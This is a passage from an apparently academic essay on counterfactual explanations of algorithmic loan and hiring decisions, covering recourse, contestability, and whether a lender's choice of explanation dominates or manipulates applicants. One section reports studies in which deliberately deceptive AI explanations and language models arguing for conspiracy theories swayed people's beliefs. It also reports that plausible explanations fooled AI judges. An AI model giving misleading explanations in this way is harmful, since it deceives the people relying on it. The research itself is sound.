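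What an explanation should include also depends on its purpose. If an applicant's age counted against her, she may want to know precisely because she cannot change it. Barocas and colleagues worry that counterfactuals, by focusing on what is easy to change, could hide that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race. Cheon and colleagues would list features only for people who can reverse the decision by changing one of them. They suggest a warning for people who need to change several, and an alert to developers or regulators about people who cannot change the outcome. Under this rule, 59 percent of refused applicants in the HELOC data would receive no list of features. That may be right for a notice meant as advice, but it is a poor rule for a notice meant to justify a refusal.

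Even a provider that only wants to give advice has to choose limits before it can calculate responsiveness. Suppose it considers incomes from zero to $100,000 and lengths of employment from our applicant's current one year up to five. She needs an income of at least $45,000, so 55 percent of the incomes would get her the loan, compared with 75 percent of the lengths of employment, and length of employment ranks first. But if the provider uses $1 billion, which Cheon and colleagues mention as a possible loose limit on income, almost every income in the range would get her the loan, and income ranks first instead.

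### What a change costs the recipient

The second assumption is that the spread of the training data is a good enough basis for comparing changes in different features. Barocas and colleagues object that the recipient cares about how much money, effort or time a change would take. A lender's records may show that incomes vary more than lengths of employment, but not whether this applicant could get a raise. The difficulty of a change also varies from person to person. Working extra hours may be easy for someone without children but impossible for a single parent.

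The lender could ask her how difficult each change would be, but people find it hard to put numbers on this. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) proposes showing people pairs of complete recommendations, asking which would be easier to follow, and inferring from the answers how difficult each feature is to change. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) treats the difficulty as unknown and proposes giving each person a set of options, assuming she will take the one that is easiest for her.

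Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose that people mark the features they cannot change and rank the rest by difficulty before the software recommends anything. They tested the effect of such personal limits on partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When everyone could change all four, an exhaustive search found a realistic recommendation for 96 percent of refused applicants. That share fell to 54 percent when applicants could change only two features, and to 22 percent when they could change only one. The limits were random rather than taken from real people, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that a lender will greatly overestimate how many people it can help if it assumes that everyone can change all the changeable features.

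A faster, approximate method still found a way to reverse the decision for 84 percent of the people with one changeable feature. But only about a quarter of people would have ended up with a profile at least as typical of the data as their original one. The provider therefore has to decide how unusual a recommendation may be.

Rankings also have to be converted into numbers. Suppose our applicant says that paying off debt is easiest for her, earning more is harder, and staying longer in her job is hardest. Budde and colleagues use a formula that assigns each rank a weight, and a setting controls how quickly the weights rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, equal steps give weights of 1, 4 and 7. If $10,000 or one year again counts as one unit, the option with the lowest weighted total is to clear her debt and earn $5,000 more. If the weights rise faster at first, the middle one might be 5.2, and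 the option with the lowest total is then to clear her debt and stay in her job for another four months. Her ranking is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of a setting she never sees.

### The rest of the recipient's life

Income and length of employment matter to people for reasons unrelated to a loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who is thinking of moving to a job with better health insurance. If a lender tells her that her length of employment was too short, staying in her current job to qualify means giving up the better insurance. A raise, by contrast, would improve an applicant's life in other ways too, so she may prefer to pursue one even if waiting until she has been employed longer is the easier way to get the loan.

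The lender knows little about any of this. It could find out more by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans, perhaps from social media. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them explanations that respect their autonomy. People might start to hide or change their friendships to protect their credit.

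They think giving up privacy isn't always a loss. Clients tell lawyers private things and let them make important decisions, and few people would say that hiring a lawyer reduces a client's autonomy. But a lawyer must act in the client's interest, and a lender has no such duty to an applicant. A lender that respects the applicant's privacy has to guess at her other goals or ignore them.

### Whether more is always better

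The loan formula is monotonic, so earning more than the lender suggested never hurts an applicant. More complex models are not always monotonic. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favors people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could lose that advantage.

They thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, that a lower income is better. Cheon and colleagues found this pattern in a model that they trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. The model refused an applicant who earned $4,100 a month but would have approved the same person if they had earned at least $581 less. Another refused applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent but not at 55 percent.

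Fewer than 7 percent of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model included at least one feature that could reverse the decision, did so when changed in the direction people would expect, and kept doing so beyond some threshold. None consisted only of such features.

These were research models, and a lender can prevent the problem by imposing monotonicity during training. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared credit models with and without such constraints on five public datasets. On the two largest, a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk typically fell by less than 0.2 percent with the constraints. A large lender can therefore usually keep its model from penalizing raises and still rank borrowers almost as well. It still has to decide which features to constrain and in which direction, and the answer is not obvious for length of employment.

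Assuming a yes-or-no outcome also hides a choice, because a lender that offers several interest rates must pick one as the target of its explanation.

### When the model changes

Acting on an explanation takes time, and lenders routinely retrain their models. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists the usual assumptions: the model is fixed, the world does not change, and the only changes come from the person seeking recourse.

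Counterfactuals are especially unreliable when these assumptions fail, because the nearest sufficient change only just gets a person to the decision boundary. If the lender raises its passing mark from 10 to 11 while our applicant works towards $45,000, she will be refused again, unless the lender treats its explanation as a promise. The lender could have told her to aim for $50,000 to be safe, but then she would have had to earn an extra $5,000 to guard against the lender's own decisions.

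Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that one more year in her job will be enough, but her $20,000 debt grows by 10 percent that year. She ends the year with 6 + 6 − 2.2 = 9.8 points. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in simulations that such trends can defeat even methods designed to be robust to uncertainty. The paper's own method takes the trends into account, but the provider has to supply a forecast of how people's circumstances will change.

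Sometimes the advice itself causes the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many may use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and the next version of the model will give it no weight. Similarly, length of employment may predict repayment only because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. If so, staying in a job on a lender's advice does not make anyone more reliable, and length of employment could stop predicting repayment.

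König and colleagues simulated this process with real data on college students. After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed standard counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80 percent. It did not fall for people whose advice had been limited to changes that would make them better qualified. The simulation made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so standard advice can fail this badly but may not usually do so. The safer method requires the provider to know which features cause success and which only indicate it.

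Another approach is to recommend changes that would lead to approval under many possible future models. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method that guarantees approval under every model in an approximate set of equally accurate replacements. A larger set makes the guarantee stronger but can require more of the applicant.

In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) studied who is disadvantaged when advice is designed to remain valid after a model is replaced. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they trained a model, generated durable advice for the people it refused, and assumed that everyone followed it. They then trained possible replacements on new data and counted how many of these people each would approve. Advice remained valid more often if it moved people to regions where approvals clearly outnumbered refusals. Those regions tend to reflect the behavior of the majority,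 and on most datasets more durable advice was associated with larger disparities between demographic groups. In some cases the disparities kept growing after the advice had reached its maximum durability.

One proposal is for lenders to take on part of the burden of keeping advice valid. A lender that is updating its model can train several equally good candidates and deploy the one under which the most past advice still holds. If each candidate independently has a 50 percent chance of approving someone who followed the advice she was given, the chance that at least one of three will approve her is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten candidates made more advice hold, and choosing the best of a hundred helped further. This protects people only at the lender that does it, whereas robust advice may also help them at other lenders.

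The calculation also covers only one person, while a lender has to use the same model for everyone. Ganesh and colleagues found that no candidate model always approved everyone who followed the advice, and they point out that two models can approve the same number of these people but not the same individuals. The lender then has to choose who will be refused again after following its advice.

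## How the explanation given changes what the recipient can do

According to Premise 3, what a person can do after a refusal depends on which explanation she receives. Her income, her debts and the law stay the same whichever explanation a lender gives in its letter, but the explanation affects what she knows about them.

### The recipient's options

After a refusal, a person can change something about herself and reapply, contest the decision, go to another organization, join others in a complaint, or do nothing. She needs several kinds of information to choose sensibly among these.

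| Option | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Change something and reapply | Which changes would be enough, and for how long |
| Contest the decision | Which information the lender used, and whether any of it was wrong or should not have counted |
| Go to another lender | Whether other lenders are likely to judge her differently |
| Join others in a complaint | Whether the lender refused other people for the same reason |
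| Do nothing | Whether anything within her reach would help |

In the earlier case of the wrong start date, the applicant has been in her job for three years, not one. Her true score is 6 + 9 − 2 = 13, so she already qualifies. She can ask for a correction whatever explanation she is given, but she has a reason to check the date only if the letter cites length of employment. If it cites an income of $45,000 instead, she may spend years trying to earn an extra $15,000 that she doesn't need.

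In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) say that people have recourse only if they have some way to reverse unfavorable decisions and know that they have it. They argue that this knowledge is part of what makes recourse valuable, because people need it to plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and she can only make a new one from steps she knows about.

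They also distinguish recourse in this sense from appeal, which is the right response when the data are wrong. The same counterfactual can lead to either. If the explanation is "If you had been in your job for two years, we would have approved you", an applicant who has been in the job for one year should wait, while an applicant who has been there for three should appeal.

Taking one option can make another harder to take. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of an academic who fails to find a job and asks the hiring committees why. Research universities advise publishing more, while small teaching colleges advise publishing less and teaching more. Following either piece of advice makes the academic a weaker candidate for the other kind of job.

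Some people also need others to act for them. In another of their examples, a health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment because it is "non-routine". The patient is on a morphine drip and can concentrate for only a few hours a day. The patient's family could challenge the "non-routine" label, but only if they know about it and the insurer will deal with them.

### Age or debt

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan based on a model's output. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age counted most against them, and the change in age is also nearest to the decision boundary.

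An applicant who is given the explanation about debt can plan to pay off the debt, earn more and reapply. The explanation about age offers no such plan, since nobody can become younger. But it gives the applicant a reason to ask whether the bank may count age at all, to look for a lender that doesn't, or to find other older people whom the bank has refused. An applicant who hears only about debt has little reason to do any of these things. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh claim only that the explanation about age *might* lead to a legal challenge. Whether the challenge would succeed depends on the law and on how the bank used age.

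The explanation about debt may not be good advice. It describes someone who owes less and earns more but is still 65. If paying off $50,000 takes five years, the applicant will be 70, and a model that counts age against people at 65 may well count it more heavily at 70.

People may suspect that a lender has left something out of its explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of how laypeople judge explanations, uses a scenario about Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who wants a loan to renovate her home. The bank's system cites her credit score and financial history, but she wonders whether the real reason was her age or retirement. Jane can ask the bank more questions, but a suspicion alone gives her little to put in a complaint.

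### The apartment fire

In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's other main case, which doesn't involve AI, a fire spreads quickly through an apartment building and makes several homes uninhabitable. The fire chief tells the landlord that the main cause was flammable building material, which broke the safety regulations. The tenants ask why the fire spread so fast. The landlord could truthfully reply that it would not have spread if the builders had followed the regulations. Tenants who hear this can claim for their losses.

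But the landlord might want to give the tenants an explanation they can act on. The landlord could then say, also truthfully, that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls, all of which they could do in their next apartments. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it absurd to think this explanation could ever be appropriate, because it treats the fire as the tenants' responsibility.

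Which explanation the tenants hear also affects whether they act together. If they hear about the building materials, they all have the same complaint against the same landlord, whereas if they hear about furniture, each thinks about their own bookshelves. Refusal letters usually resemble the furniture explanation, since each describes one person's deficiencies. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether people who have been arrested will be arrested again. Its scores may partly reflect how the police treat certain neighborhoods, but a defendant would not learn this from an explanation that lists only their own record.

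The landlord analogy does not always hold, because the landlord broke a rule, while a lender that refuses someone who has defaulted on several loans may have done nothing wrong. In that case it is reasonable to tell the person what to change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant, but they object that giving advice about what to change presupposes a fair and reliable system. A recipient cannot tell from the advice whether the system is fair and reliable.

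### One year or two

An explanation can also limit someone's options when the lender has broken no rule and hidden no sensitive feature. Suppose the lender in the loan example offers two loans, one at 14 percent for applicants who score at least 10 points and one at 7 percent for those who score at least 13. Our applicant has 7 points and wants to borrow $10,000.

The lender tells her that one more year in her job would have been enough. She waits a year, reaches 10 points and borrows at 14 percent. If she repays none of the principal during the first year, she pays $1,400 in interest. The lender could have told her, just as truthfully, that with two more years in the job she would have reached 13 points and paid $700 in interest.

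The borrower will presumably see the rate before she signs, so the lender has not concealed the price. But she doesn't know that three more points would halve the rate. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower in this position, who may assume that the rate she is offered is the only one available.

If she had known about the second threshold, she would not have had to wait two years. Clearing her debt and earning $5,000 more during the first year would have given her another three points, for a total of 13 at the end of that year. Taking the expensive loan could even delay the cheaper one. If the lender counts the new $10,000 as debt, she will have 6 + 9 − 3 = 12 points after the second year, one short of the threshold.

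The cheaper loan is not better for everyone. A person who needs a car to get to work may lose far more than $700 by waiting another year. But an applicant can weigh the cost of waiting against the interest only if she knows about both thresholds. If the lender tells her about only the lower one, it has in effect made the choice for her. Whether this influence amounts to domination or manipulation is a separate question.

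### Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

A person can know the reason for a refusal and still be unable to challenge the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose letter cites an insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She learns why the lender refused her, but not whether the decision was right, and she has no evidence that it was wrong.

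Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask what information a person needs to contest a decision. In their view, it is enough for the information to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone ought to review the case, even if it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Some counterfactuals meet this standard on their own. For example, a job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has a basis for demanding a review.

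Some explanations enable a recipient to contest a decision only in combination with other facts about her situation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm that used personality tests screened him out. To contest this, he first had to know that he would have got an interview with better test results. He then had to show that his results reflected his disorder and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs indicated that the disorder had not affected his performance. Another applicant given the same explanation but without such reports might be unable to contest the decision.

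Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic. Suppose a LIME explanation indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This seems backwards, so she suspects the model is wrong. They prove that even if her intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to hers. The model may still be right about her, and since most models make some errors, the lender has little reason to change its decision.

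They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- an incorrect entry in the applicant's file that changes the decision
- relevant facts about her that the model never considered
- disagreement about her among equally good models

For the last of these they derive a minimum chance of error. If 30 percent of the models the lender could equally well have built would approve her and 70 percent would refuse her, one of these models picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The chance is 30 percent if her data warrant a refusal and 70 percent if they warrant approval.

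This is a serious objection to premise 3 as it applies to contesting decisions. If no ordinary explanation gives people enough evidence to win, the choice among explanations has little effect on who wins, though it can still affect who tries. The applicant with the wrong start date needs her employment records to prove her case, but she won't fetch them until something makes her suspect the date. Freiesleben and colleagues also consider only decisions that are mistaken by the lender's own standards. They set aside challenges to those standards, such as an objection to counting age, so their argument has little bearing on the case of the 65-year-old.

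### Recourse or understanding

A letter to a 65-year-old with room for only one explanation could cite either their debt or their age. Which one it should cite depends on what explanations should be for, and philosophers disagree about that.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend recourse with an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that some goods are valuable because they would survive a change of circumstances. A friend, for example, would still help you if things went badly. Similarly, people with recourse can expect to recover from bad decisions in general, so they can make long-term plans and trust the institutions around them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also give a Kantian argument from dignity. Respecting people includes respecting their capacity to choose goals and direct their own lives, and to exercise that capacity they need to know what it would take to get a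 different result.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reject the "recourse-first" view that feasible, actionable explanations are ethically preferable. On their "understanding-first" view, an explanation should convey the core reasons for a decision. For example, ripe apples fall mainly because their stems weaken and the Earth pulls on them. The moon's gravity has a small effect too, but mentioning only the moon would not explain much. Similarly, telling the 65-year-old that less debt and more income would have got them the loan is true but leaves out the main reason for the decision.

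They also worry that a provider could search through thousands of counterfactuals for one that suits it. They call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which scientists adjust an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. Tailoring explanations to what each person finds feasible makes such a search easier to justify.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the complaint that recourse burdens the people with the least time and money. They reply that recourse already exists and that the rich have more of it. A wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and a well-connected person can call in a favor to get a job. They want to distribute recourse more fairly. To avoid implying that applicants have only themselves to blame, they suggest that a notice can explain what to change and how to appeal if the data are wrong, and can warn applicants when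 even the easiest change would probably be too hard. Recourse also has practical value, because an applicant who learns only that age counted against them, and who doesn't want to go to court, still needs a loan.

The best defense of understanding is that it also helps people plan. Someone who knows that age was decisive can stop trying to qualify for a loan from this bank. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare understanding to learning the rules of a game rather than being told a single move. In the example of the loan with two interest rates, an applicant who knew the formula and both thresholds could work out for herself how to reach 13 points within a year.

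The two sides differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not object to giving people advice, but they think providers should always include an explanation aimed at understanding and, as *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes, should call the advice a recommendation. Both sides could accept a letter that gives age as the main reason and adds what the applicant might do about debt and income.

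The understanding-first view still leaves the choice with the provider, because someone has to decide which reasons are the core ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for this and suspect that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. In the loan example, even a lender that wanted to state the core reason would first have to choose a comparison group.

Huang and Grote object that the core reason may not be what a person needs to contest a decision. In their example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest sufficient change. He would also have got it if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to challenge the decision on the ground of race even if race was not the primary reason for it. People cannot easily change most of the features that an employer must not use, so the explanation that helps someone contest a decision will rarely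 help them reapply.

Finding every explanation that could support a challenge is a lot of work because the provider has to test combinations of features. For example, a woman who isn't white might still have been refused an interview if only her race or only her sex had been different, but been offered one if she were a white man. With three features, each changed in only one way, the provider has seven combinations to test, and with ten it has 1,023.

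### How people respond to explanations

The conclusion is about what recipients will do as well as what they can do, so it matters whether people act on the explanations they receive. The experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether they do.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how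 strongly they would recommend each change as a way to earn more.

People who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. Seeing the prediction alone did not significantly change the recommendations. But people who read the counterfactuals did not consider the factors significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. They seem to have taken a statement about how the model works as evidence of what would cause Tom to earn more. In a second experiment, which brought the total to 364 participants, the effect was weaker when people were reminded that AI systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes.

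An applicant might make the same mistake with a lender's explanation and conclude that staying in a job makes people more creditworthy. But people advising an imaginary friend don't bear the consequences, and they may be more careful with decisions about their own lives.

Counterfactuals do not always change what people do. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) gave eight US state judges fictional cases in which a risk assessment tool recommended whether to release a defendant before trial. Each judge made a decision, then saw counterfactuals for the recommendation and could revise it. At first the judges thought the counterfactuals described real changes to the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, and no decision changed. The researchers suspect this is because legal training teaches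 judges to focus on the defendant in front of them. The sample is tiny, and judges make decisions rather than receive them. Still, the judges misread the counterfactuals even though all eight already used the tool in their work and had just had a tutorial on the counterfactuals, so an applicant who gets one sentence in a letter could easily misread it too.

Yacoby and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2019 in which how an explanation was presented changed how fair people thought a decision was. A lender that can make a refusal seem fairer may receive fewer challenges. But people sometimes accept decisions they think are unfair, so fairness ratings are a poor substitute for counting challenges.

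Larger experiments have tested explanations written by language models. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,192 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong.

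A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

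These explanations were false, whereas premise 3 is about true explanations that leave things out. The headlines were also unrelated to the participants' own lives. The study is still relevant because it found that a stated reason, even a bad one, can influence people beyond the effect of the verdict it comes with.

Recipients may increasingly get their explanations in conversation. Jane, in the scenario, puts her question to a chatbot on the bank's website. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a language model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The models could talk people into believing the theories. Asking another AI system to check an explanation may not protect the recipient either. Cai, Wang and colleagues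 (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plausible explanations made 14 models about 13 percentage points less likely, on average, to reject wrong answers to questions about images.

None of these experiments followed real applicants after a refusal, and none measured whether an explanation made people more or less willing to contest a decision. They make it plausible that the choice of explanation changes what recipients do, but give no estimate of how often or by how much. A lender could test this directly by sending refused applicants one of two equally true explanations at random, then counting how many in each group reapplied, disputed the decision or borrowed elsewhere.

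## What kind of power the choice of explanation gives

Suppose a lender ran that experiment on two groups of 100 refused applicants, and every letter was true. In the group whose letters cited length of employment, 40 people stayed in their jobs to qualify, compared with only 15 in the group whose letters cited income. The same formula had refused both groups, so the difference of 25 people comes from the lender's choice of letter.

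A lender that refuses a loan has a further power when it chooses how to explain the refusal. Barocas and colleagues trace this power to two sources. The lender has to leave most of the model out of the explanation, so it selects what the applicant learns. It also has to make assumptions about her life, and where her preferences are unclear, it can decide as it sees fit. The power to decide on the loan and the power to explain the decision can also belong to different parties, since whoever provides the explanation may not own the model.

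A lender that sent bare refusals would have only the first power, which is why Barocas and colleagues call the second one new.

### Power over someone and power to do something

In the political scientist Robert Dahl's standard 1957 definition, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarizes it, A has power over B to the degree that A can make B act differently than B otherwise would. The lender in the experiment has power by this definition, but how much depends on the point of comparison. The letter about employment kept 25 more people in their jobs than the letter about income did, and the difference could be larger or smaller when compared with a refusal with no explanation.

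An explanation can increase the recipient's power as well as the provider's. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points out that a person who learns how to reverse a decision can bring about something she could not before. But she has to take the advice on trust, so whoever selects it gains power over her. Pamuk calls this "empowering subjection", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Arash Abizadeh. Abizadeh meant that people who submit to a leader can gain power by doing so, while Pamuk emphasizes that they have still submitted.

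Some political scientists would call the choice of explanation a form of influence rather than power. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, reserve the word "power" for cases in which one person gives in to another for fear of losing something they value, and use "influence" for changing what someone does without a threat. They imagine a sentry who threatens to shoot a man unless he halts. If the man halts only because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the threat made no difference and the sentry exercised no power.

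A refusal letter contains no threat, so in this narrower sense of "power" the lender mostly has influence. The argument about explanations uses Dahl's wider sense, but readers who prefer the narrower one can replace "power" with "influence" without weakening the argument.

### Questions that never come up

In an earlier article, *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by controlling the agenda. A person does this by shaping values and institutional practices so that the public considers only issues that are fairly harmless to that person. The 1963 article adds an example from a study of a small American town, where school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's values and customs were against them.

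A letter that gives only some of the reasons can also keep the recipient from thinking to question the others. The school administrators knew what their grievance was, but if the bank tells the 65-year-old applicant only about debt, the applicant has no reason to ask whether a bank may consider age.

The comparison works better for a pattern of letters than for a single one, since Bachrach and Baratz were writing about public issues. A bank that leaves age out of one letter hides a fact from one person, but if it leaves age out of every letter, older applicants may never discover that they share a complaint.

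Advice about recourse narrows the agenda even when it covers every feature that matters. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that recourse usually begins after the target, such as credit or admission, has been fixed. A letter explaining how to qualify does not address whether the requirements are reasonable.

### Options removed, replaced or misrepresented

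The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work on robust goods came up in the defense of recourse, has a detailed theory of what makes a choice unfree. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, distinguishes three ways to hinder an option:

- Removal makes the option impossible to choose.
- Replacement attaches a penalty, which turns the option into a different and worse one.
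- Misrepresentation misleads the person about whether the option is available or what it is like, either by deceiving her or by manipulating how she understands it.

A true letter does not remove or replace any of the recipient's options. The applicant whose letter mentions income can still pay off her debt, and nobody will fine her for it.

Misrepresentation is harder to rule out. In the example with two interest rates, the applicant may wrongly conclude that 14 percent is the only rate on offer, even though the letter contains no false statements. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a similar risk in simplified models that are accurate only near one person's case, which can mislead anyone who does not know their limits.

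Whether the lender has hindered her depends on what she would have done without the letter. If she had meant to ask about cheaper loans and dropped the idea because the letter seemed complete, the lender hindered an option she already had. If it had never occurred to her that rates vary, the lender only failed to give her a new one. Pettit's theory treats these cases differently, because hindering an option reduces freedom while adding one expands it.

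In both cases, though, she cannot choose the cheaper loan. Pettit's earlier chapter *Freedom as non-domination* (2013) holds that an option is available only if the person can take it and realizes that she can. A true but selective explanation can therefore leave someone with fewer options than a fuller one would have, even when it takes none away.

### Domination

On Pettit's view, a person can be unfree even if nobody hinders her. If a doorkeeper leaves every door open but could shut any of them, people can walk through as they please only because the doorkeeper lets them. Roman republicans made the same point about a slave with a kindly master.

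Pettit calls this domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a three-part definition from 1996, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

The lender's position fits this definition fairly well. The applicant can wait, contest the decision or go elsewhere, and the lender can interfere with her choice by selecting facts that give her a false picture of those options. It runs little risk, since she cannot compare her letter with the ones it could have sent. No single letter can prove or disprove domination, because domination depends on what the lender could do, and a lender that sends a helpful letter may have been free to send a misleading one.

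But domination comes in degrees, and this kind is limited. A lender that must tell the truth cannot make an applicant believe whatever it likes. It has little choice of explanation when the applicant's income is the main problem on every comparison. It also has less power over an applicant who can go to other lenders, or if a regulator might catch it. An employer who can fire people at will, one of Pettit's examples, has much more power over them.

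### Manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Unlike domination, manipulation requires a party to act.

Selective letters are often partly covert, because the applicant knows that the lender wrote to her but not that it could have sent a different letter that was also true. This alone doesn't make the letters manipulative, since a lender that always reports the smallest change that would have altered its decision may not be exploiting any weakness.

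Suppose another lender knows that people tend to mistake counterfactuals for advice about causes, as they did in Tešić and Hahn's experiment. It picks a letter because that mistake will keep applicants busy and stop them from complaining. This lender manipulates applicants, even if its letter is word for word the same as the first lender's.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation more widely, as "sometimes hidden, always careless". Roughly, a manipulator wants to affect people and does not care whether those people see good reasons for what they do. On this account, a lender that tests many letters and keeps the one that brings the fewest complaints may be manipulating people even if it announces the practice.

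### Four providers

The following four lenders all tell the truth, and nobody supervises them.

| How the lender chooses | Changes what applicants do | Dominates | Manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly | Yes, toward what it thinks is good for them | Yes | Usually not |
| At random | Yes, but in no chosen direction | Yes, if it can stop | No |
| By an unexamined default setting | Yes, often in one direction | Yes | Not on Susser and colleagues' definition |
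| It offers every explanation | Yes, but they choose the direction | Yes, if it can stop | No |

The kind lender thinks our applicant needs a car soon, so it tells her how to get the loan at 14 percent and does not mention the cheaper one. The lender may be right, but she will never know she had a choice. Huang and Grote note that organizations can use recourse advice to steer people, and that this may be paternalistic even when the recommended changes seem to be in those people's interest. The lender still dominates her despite its kindness, because she depends on its staying kind.

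The lender that chooses at random flips a coin to decide whether to send the letter about income or the one about employment, so it cannot favor itself or the applicant. If her file contains the wrong start date, she has a 50 percent chance of getting the letter that would lead her to check it. Pamuk objects that random selection fails to give people's interests due consideration. The lender also decides which letters go into the draw and can stop using the coin whenever it likes. It would lose the power to choose if it had to use the coin and draw from a list someone else had written.

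The third lender installed its software years ago and never looked at the settings. The software counts $10,000 of income, one year in the job and $10,000 of debt as one unit each, and finds the smallest total change that would get an applicant approved. One unit of employment adds three points, more than a unit of anything else, so the lender advises *every* refused applicant to stay in their job longer. Someone who earns $60,000, has two years in the job and owes $110,000 also scores 7 and gets the advice to wait a year. An applicant whose file includes another person's debt will not learn from the letter that debt counts. If one unit of income were $20,000, the lender would advise every refused applicant to get a raise.

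Nobody at this lender intended any of that, so Susser and colleagues' definition does not apply. Klenk's might, if the lender cared about the effect of its letters but not about whether they informed people. Agenda control is also a doubtful description. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for not distinguishing covert control from cases where a general bias in the system keeps an issue from coming up. The default setting is such a bias. It still has a larger and more uniform effect than the coin, and the lender could change it at any time. Until it does, the software company that chose the default has much of the influence.

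The fourth lender offers every explanation. For the loan model, it can simply print the formula, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can find the route that suits her. For a model with hundreds of features, a complete list would be useless without someone to sort it. Pamuk argues that full transparency gives power to the experts who select and translate technical information for everyone else. Those experts often work for the companies that built the systems. The power to choose the explanation then moves to someone the applicant may know even less about.

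### The autonomy paradox

People who argue for explanations want them to support autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. Barocas and colleagues describe a paradox facing a lender that tries to choose explanations well for applicants. If the lender guesses what would suit an applicant, it decides on her behalf what is good for her, but investigating would invade her privacy, which is itself part of autonomy.

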